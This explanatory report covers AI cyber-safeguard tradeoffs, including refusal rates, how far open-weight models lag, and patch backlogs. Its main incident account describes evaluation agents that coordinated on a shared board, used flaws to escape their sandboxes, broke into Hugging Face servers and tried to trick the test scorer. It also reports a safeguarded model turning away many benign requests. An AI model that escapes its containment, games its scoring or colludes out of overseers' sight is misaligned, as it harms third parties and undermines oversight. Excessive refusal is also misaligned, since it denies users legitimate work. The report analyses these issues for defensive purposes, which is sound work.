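An outside test in biology gives a better idea of the tradeoff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra let through roughly half as many harmful requests as Sol but turned away nearly five times as many benign ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional refusals prevent, which the test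 doesn't measure.

Vetting users takes time at the start, but it can reduce friction later by letting a developer relax its blocks. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 76.9% of the tasks that involved imitating an attack, compared with 7.4% under standard access. This helps honest penetration testers, but anyone who steals a tester's account gets the same access.

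## Risks that safeguards around one company's model do not reach

Even if every safeguard around GPT-6 Astra worked as intended, an attacker could still use another model, and Astra itself could still do something harmful that its user never asked for.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker banned by OpenAI can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No developer can monitor or withdraw such a model, and it probably keeps most of its cyber skill even if its developer tried to remove it. The value of OpenAI's safeguards therefore depends on how much less an attacker can do with open-weight models than with OpenAI's.

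In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of this gap. It concludes that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

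On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or solving a cryptography problem, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest cyber models. V4-Pro therefore trails by more than the headline range in long attacks.

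AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, and a model that stalls may be bad at long-term planning rather than at hacking. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they are probably slightly more capable than they appeared.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much capability separates the models. The closed models AISI used for comparison were all released by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had observed. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

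A later evaluation suggests that the hardest skills may take longer to spread. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2 and all earlier open-weight models. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. One test used 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine to measure how far a model gets towards a full exploit. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest levels. This evaluation and the earlier one used different tests, so they don't show whether the overall gap widened after July.

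Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits, and AISI met little resistance from the two models it tested in July. Those models were also cheaper, at advertised prices of $46 for a full run on the simulated network with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Attackers can also divide their work among several models, using each for the parts it will do.

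### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a closed model can find a certain flaw in March, and no open-weight model can find it until August. If defenders use the closed model to find the flaw and everyone installs the patch before August, the open-weight model's ability to find it no longer helps attackers. If nobody patches the flaw, the delay only postpones the attack.

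The benefit of the delay depends on how long it lasts and how quickly defenders repair flaws. In a hypothetical example, only the strongest closed models can find a set of 1,000 flaws, and defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, with the shares invented for illustration.

| Share repaired each month | Flaws left after four months | Flaws left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
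| 10% | 656 | 478 |
| 20% | 410 | 210 |

Repairing flaws twice as fast for four months leaves fewer of them than repairing at the old speed for three months longer. A developer that restricts its model to gain time should therefore care a great deal about what happens to the flaws the model finds.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its models find in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, it showed the following:

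| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The biggest drop comes before flaws are reported to maintainers, because people must first reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. To get around it, the company sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. Users may not have installed the 629 patches, so the flaws may remain on their systems.

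Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, recorded the dashboard's figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, so reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no new ones arrived. This estimate somewhat overstates the problem, because some reports are wrong or duplicates, and maintainers reasonably leave some real but harmless bugs unfixed.

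Anthropic's patch count was low in May partly because many of the reports were less than 90 days old, and finders customarily keep a flaw secret for that long to give maintainers time to repair it. By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no patch.

eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that a serious bug takes about two weeks to fix on average, which would fit easily into a four-month delay. But the same few people have many bugs to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to respond.

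*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view of Project Glasswing. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That count is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the standard vulnerability catalog to Anthropic. VulnCheck has a stronger case that the project burdens maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

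VulnCheck also objects that the ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Users are just as safe if somebody else got the flaw fixed first, so a duplicate isn't necessarily a failure. But duplicates show that other people can find the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers.

Attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the low number could equally mean that defenders found the flaws in time. One of the exploited flaws, in the publishing software Ghost, let outsiders read a site's database by inserting commands into its queries, much like the flaw in the hypothetical shop's order page.

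Companies that own their code can patch it faster than volunteers can. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for checking code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. That is almost four times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the 164 days after May 22, although the customers' flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix.

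Large organizations find flaws much faster than they repair them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Glasswing partners and Anthropic found more than 135,000 flaws, over 33,000 of them high-severity or critical. It counts more than 9,300 patches. If each patch repaired one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had a patch, but one patch can repair several. The partner data came from only 33 organizations.

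### Whether the delay justifies the restrictions

The figures on open-weight models and on patching lend some support to defenders' complaint that restrictions mostly hurt them. Criminals can get help with exploits from Kimi K3, and weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Claude Fable 5, so blocking the strongest model doesn't always deprive an attacker of anything. If most reported flaws remain unpatched for months, the delay that restrictions create protects fewer people than its supporters assume.

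Supporters of restrictions can answer that even a partial lead is useful, because attackers can't later use the flaws that defenders repair during it. Open models cost little to run, but an attacker with a weaker model may also have to make more attempts, finish the difficult steps by hand or hire someone who can, and some attackers will give up.

The argument for restrictions is strongest for work that open-weight models still do badly, such as building complete exploits for a modern browser, and weak for finding simple flaws, which many models can do. Developers should loosen a restriction once freely available models can do the same work. Until then, the restriction is worthwhile mainly if defenders get the stronger model early and have enough people to act on what it finds. Funding defenders' use of models helps only partly, because people still have to check the patches that models write.

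### When nobody asked for the attack

When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it named malicious users and misaligned models as two pathways to severe harm. A misaligned model pursues goals or uses methods its developers don't want, and it can do damage even if every user is honest.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to exploit a vulnerability to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was responsible for most of the activity.

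The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. They exchanged messages through a software service that the sandboxes shared, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then searched Hugging Face for material about the test. Using login credentials left exposed online and other previously unknown flaws, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

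METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the safety organization Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

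The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within four hours they had found a general way to obtain the hidden answers by cheating, but many wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

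Vetting users could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the test. A perfect identity check would have approved everyone involved, and there was no customer account to ban. The same thing could happen at a penetration-testing firm with legitimate access. Its staff might ask a model to test one client's server, and the model might also attack the client's supplier because that looked like a quicker way in.

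Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. One internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI repaired the shared service after an outage in early July and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. It linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

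### Would the production safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI's claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident is based on its own retrospective tests. OpenAI found that its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software around its coding tool Codex reduced the model's tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested.

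These results make the claim plausible, especially since they concern several safeguards. But ExploitGym asks for exploits, so the classifiers would have flagged the work and prevented the break-in by blocking the test itself. OpenAI relaxes such classifiers for the vetted defenders in Daybreak, so those users depend more on the remaining protections.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors during the investigation to better recognize the kinds of behavior involved, and an incident it has already studied is easier to catch than a new one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which didn't happen on June 27.

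METR and Redwood did not test the claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Greenblatt notes that METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI still had to agree to what the investigators would examine.

Since the incident, OpenAI has added three kinds of protection. In alignment training, it rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. It isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and other systems. It also monitors the actions and reasoning of its stronger models during tests and training that involve tools, and has clearer rules about who can stop a run.

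The alignment training may already have had some effect. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, a test modeled on this incident mainly measures whether Astra would repeat it.

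The isolation measures address a common-cause failure. The agents had used one service both to communicate and to reach the internet, so its weaknesses undermined two barriers at once. OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be independent of one another, a condition OpenAI did not state when it argued for layers in December 2025. But better isolation alone is unlikely to be enough. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

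These protections also cover only OpenAI's own systems. The company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be about as capable, and whoever runs those models will decide how carefully to contain them.

### Protecting the targets

Safeguards at the target can work no matter which model carries out an attack or whether a person ordered it. For example, if a company requires a second proof of identity at login, a stolen password alone won't let anyone in. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends this measure along with safer default settings, detailed logs, and faster testing and installation of patches.

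Faster installation matters because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Oracle has moved to a monthly cycle for critical security fixes, but this helps only customers who install them promptly. A hospital may have good reasons to wait, since a faulty update could stop equipment that patients depend on. For systems that an organization can't patch without disrupting essential services, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends other protections, which the organization should also test. The organization might, for instance, disconnect an old machine from the internet.

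The same open letter calls for software with security built in, including code written by AI, and for systems that give each user and program only the access it needs. Limiting access reduces the damage from flaws nobody has found yet, whereas a patch removes one known flaw. The letter also asks governments to pay for defenses at essential services that lack money or staff, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments practical help. This support would more directly address the shortage Glasswing exposed than another scanning tool would.

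OpenAI's letter proposes measuring progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. These are better measures than the number of flaws found, which can rise for months while users become hardly any safer.

Companies and governments can also share information about threats, so that one victim's discovery helps others block the same attack. In July, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's research systems three days after Hugging Face announced its breach. A quicker exchange of technical evidence might have helped OpenAI find its own agents sooner.

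Common rules for developers could make such cooperation depend less on goodwill. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious AI misbehavior. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what happened, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR and Redwood had some of this access in the Hugging Face case, but only within limits agreed with OpenAI.

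Neither METR's proposal nor OpenAI's letter binds anyone. The Trump administration signed a scaled-back executive order on AI security in June 2026, as CyberScoop reported, but executive orders mainly direct the government's own agencies. Lasting duties for private developers would normally require legislation, and a US law would do little to control a developer in Beijing or copies of a model that people around the world have already downloaded.
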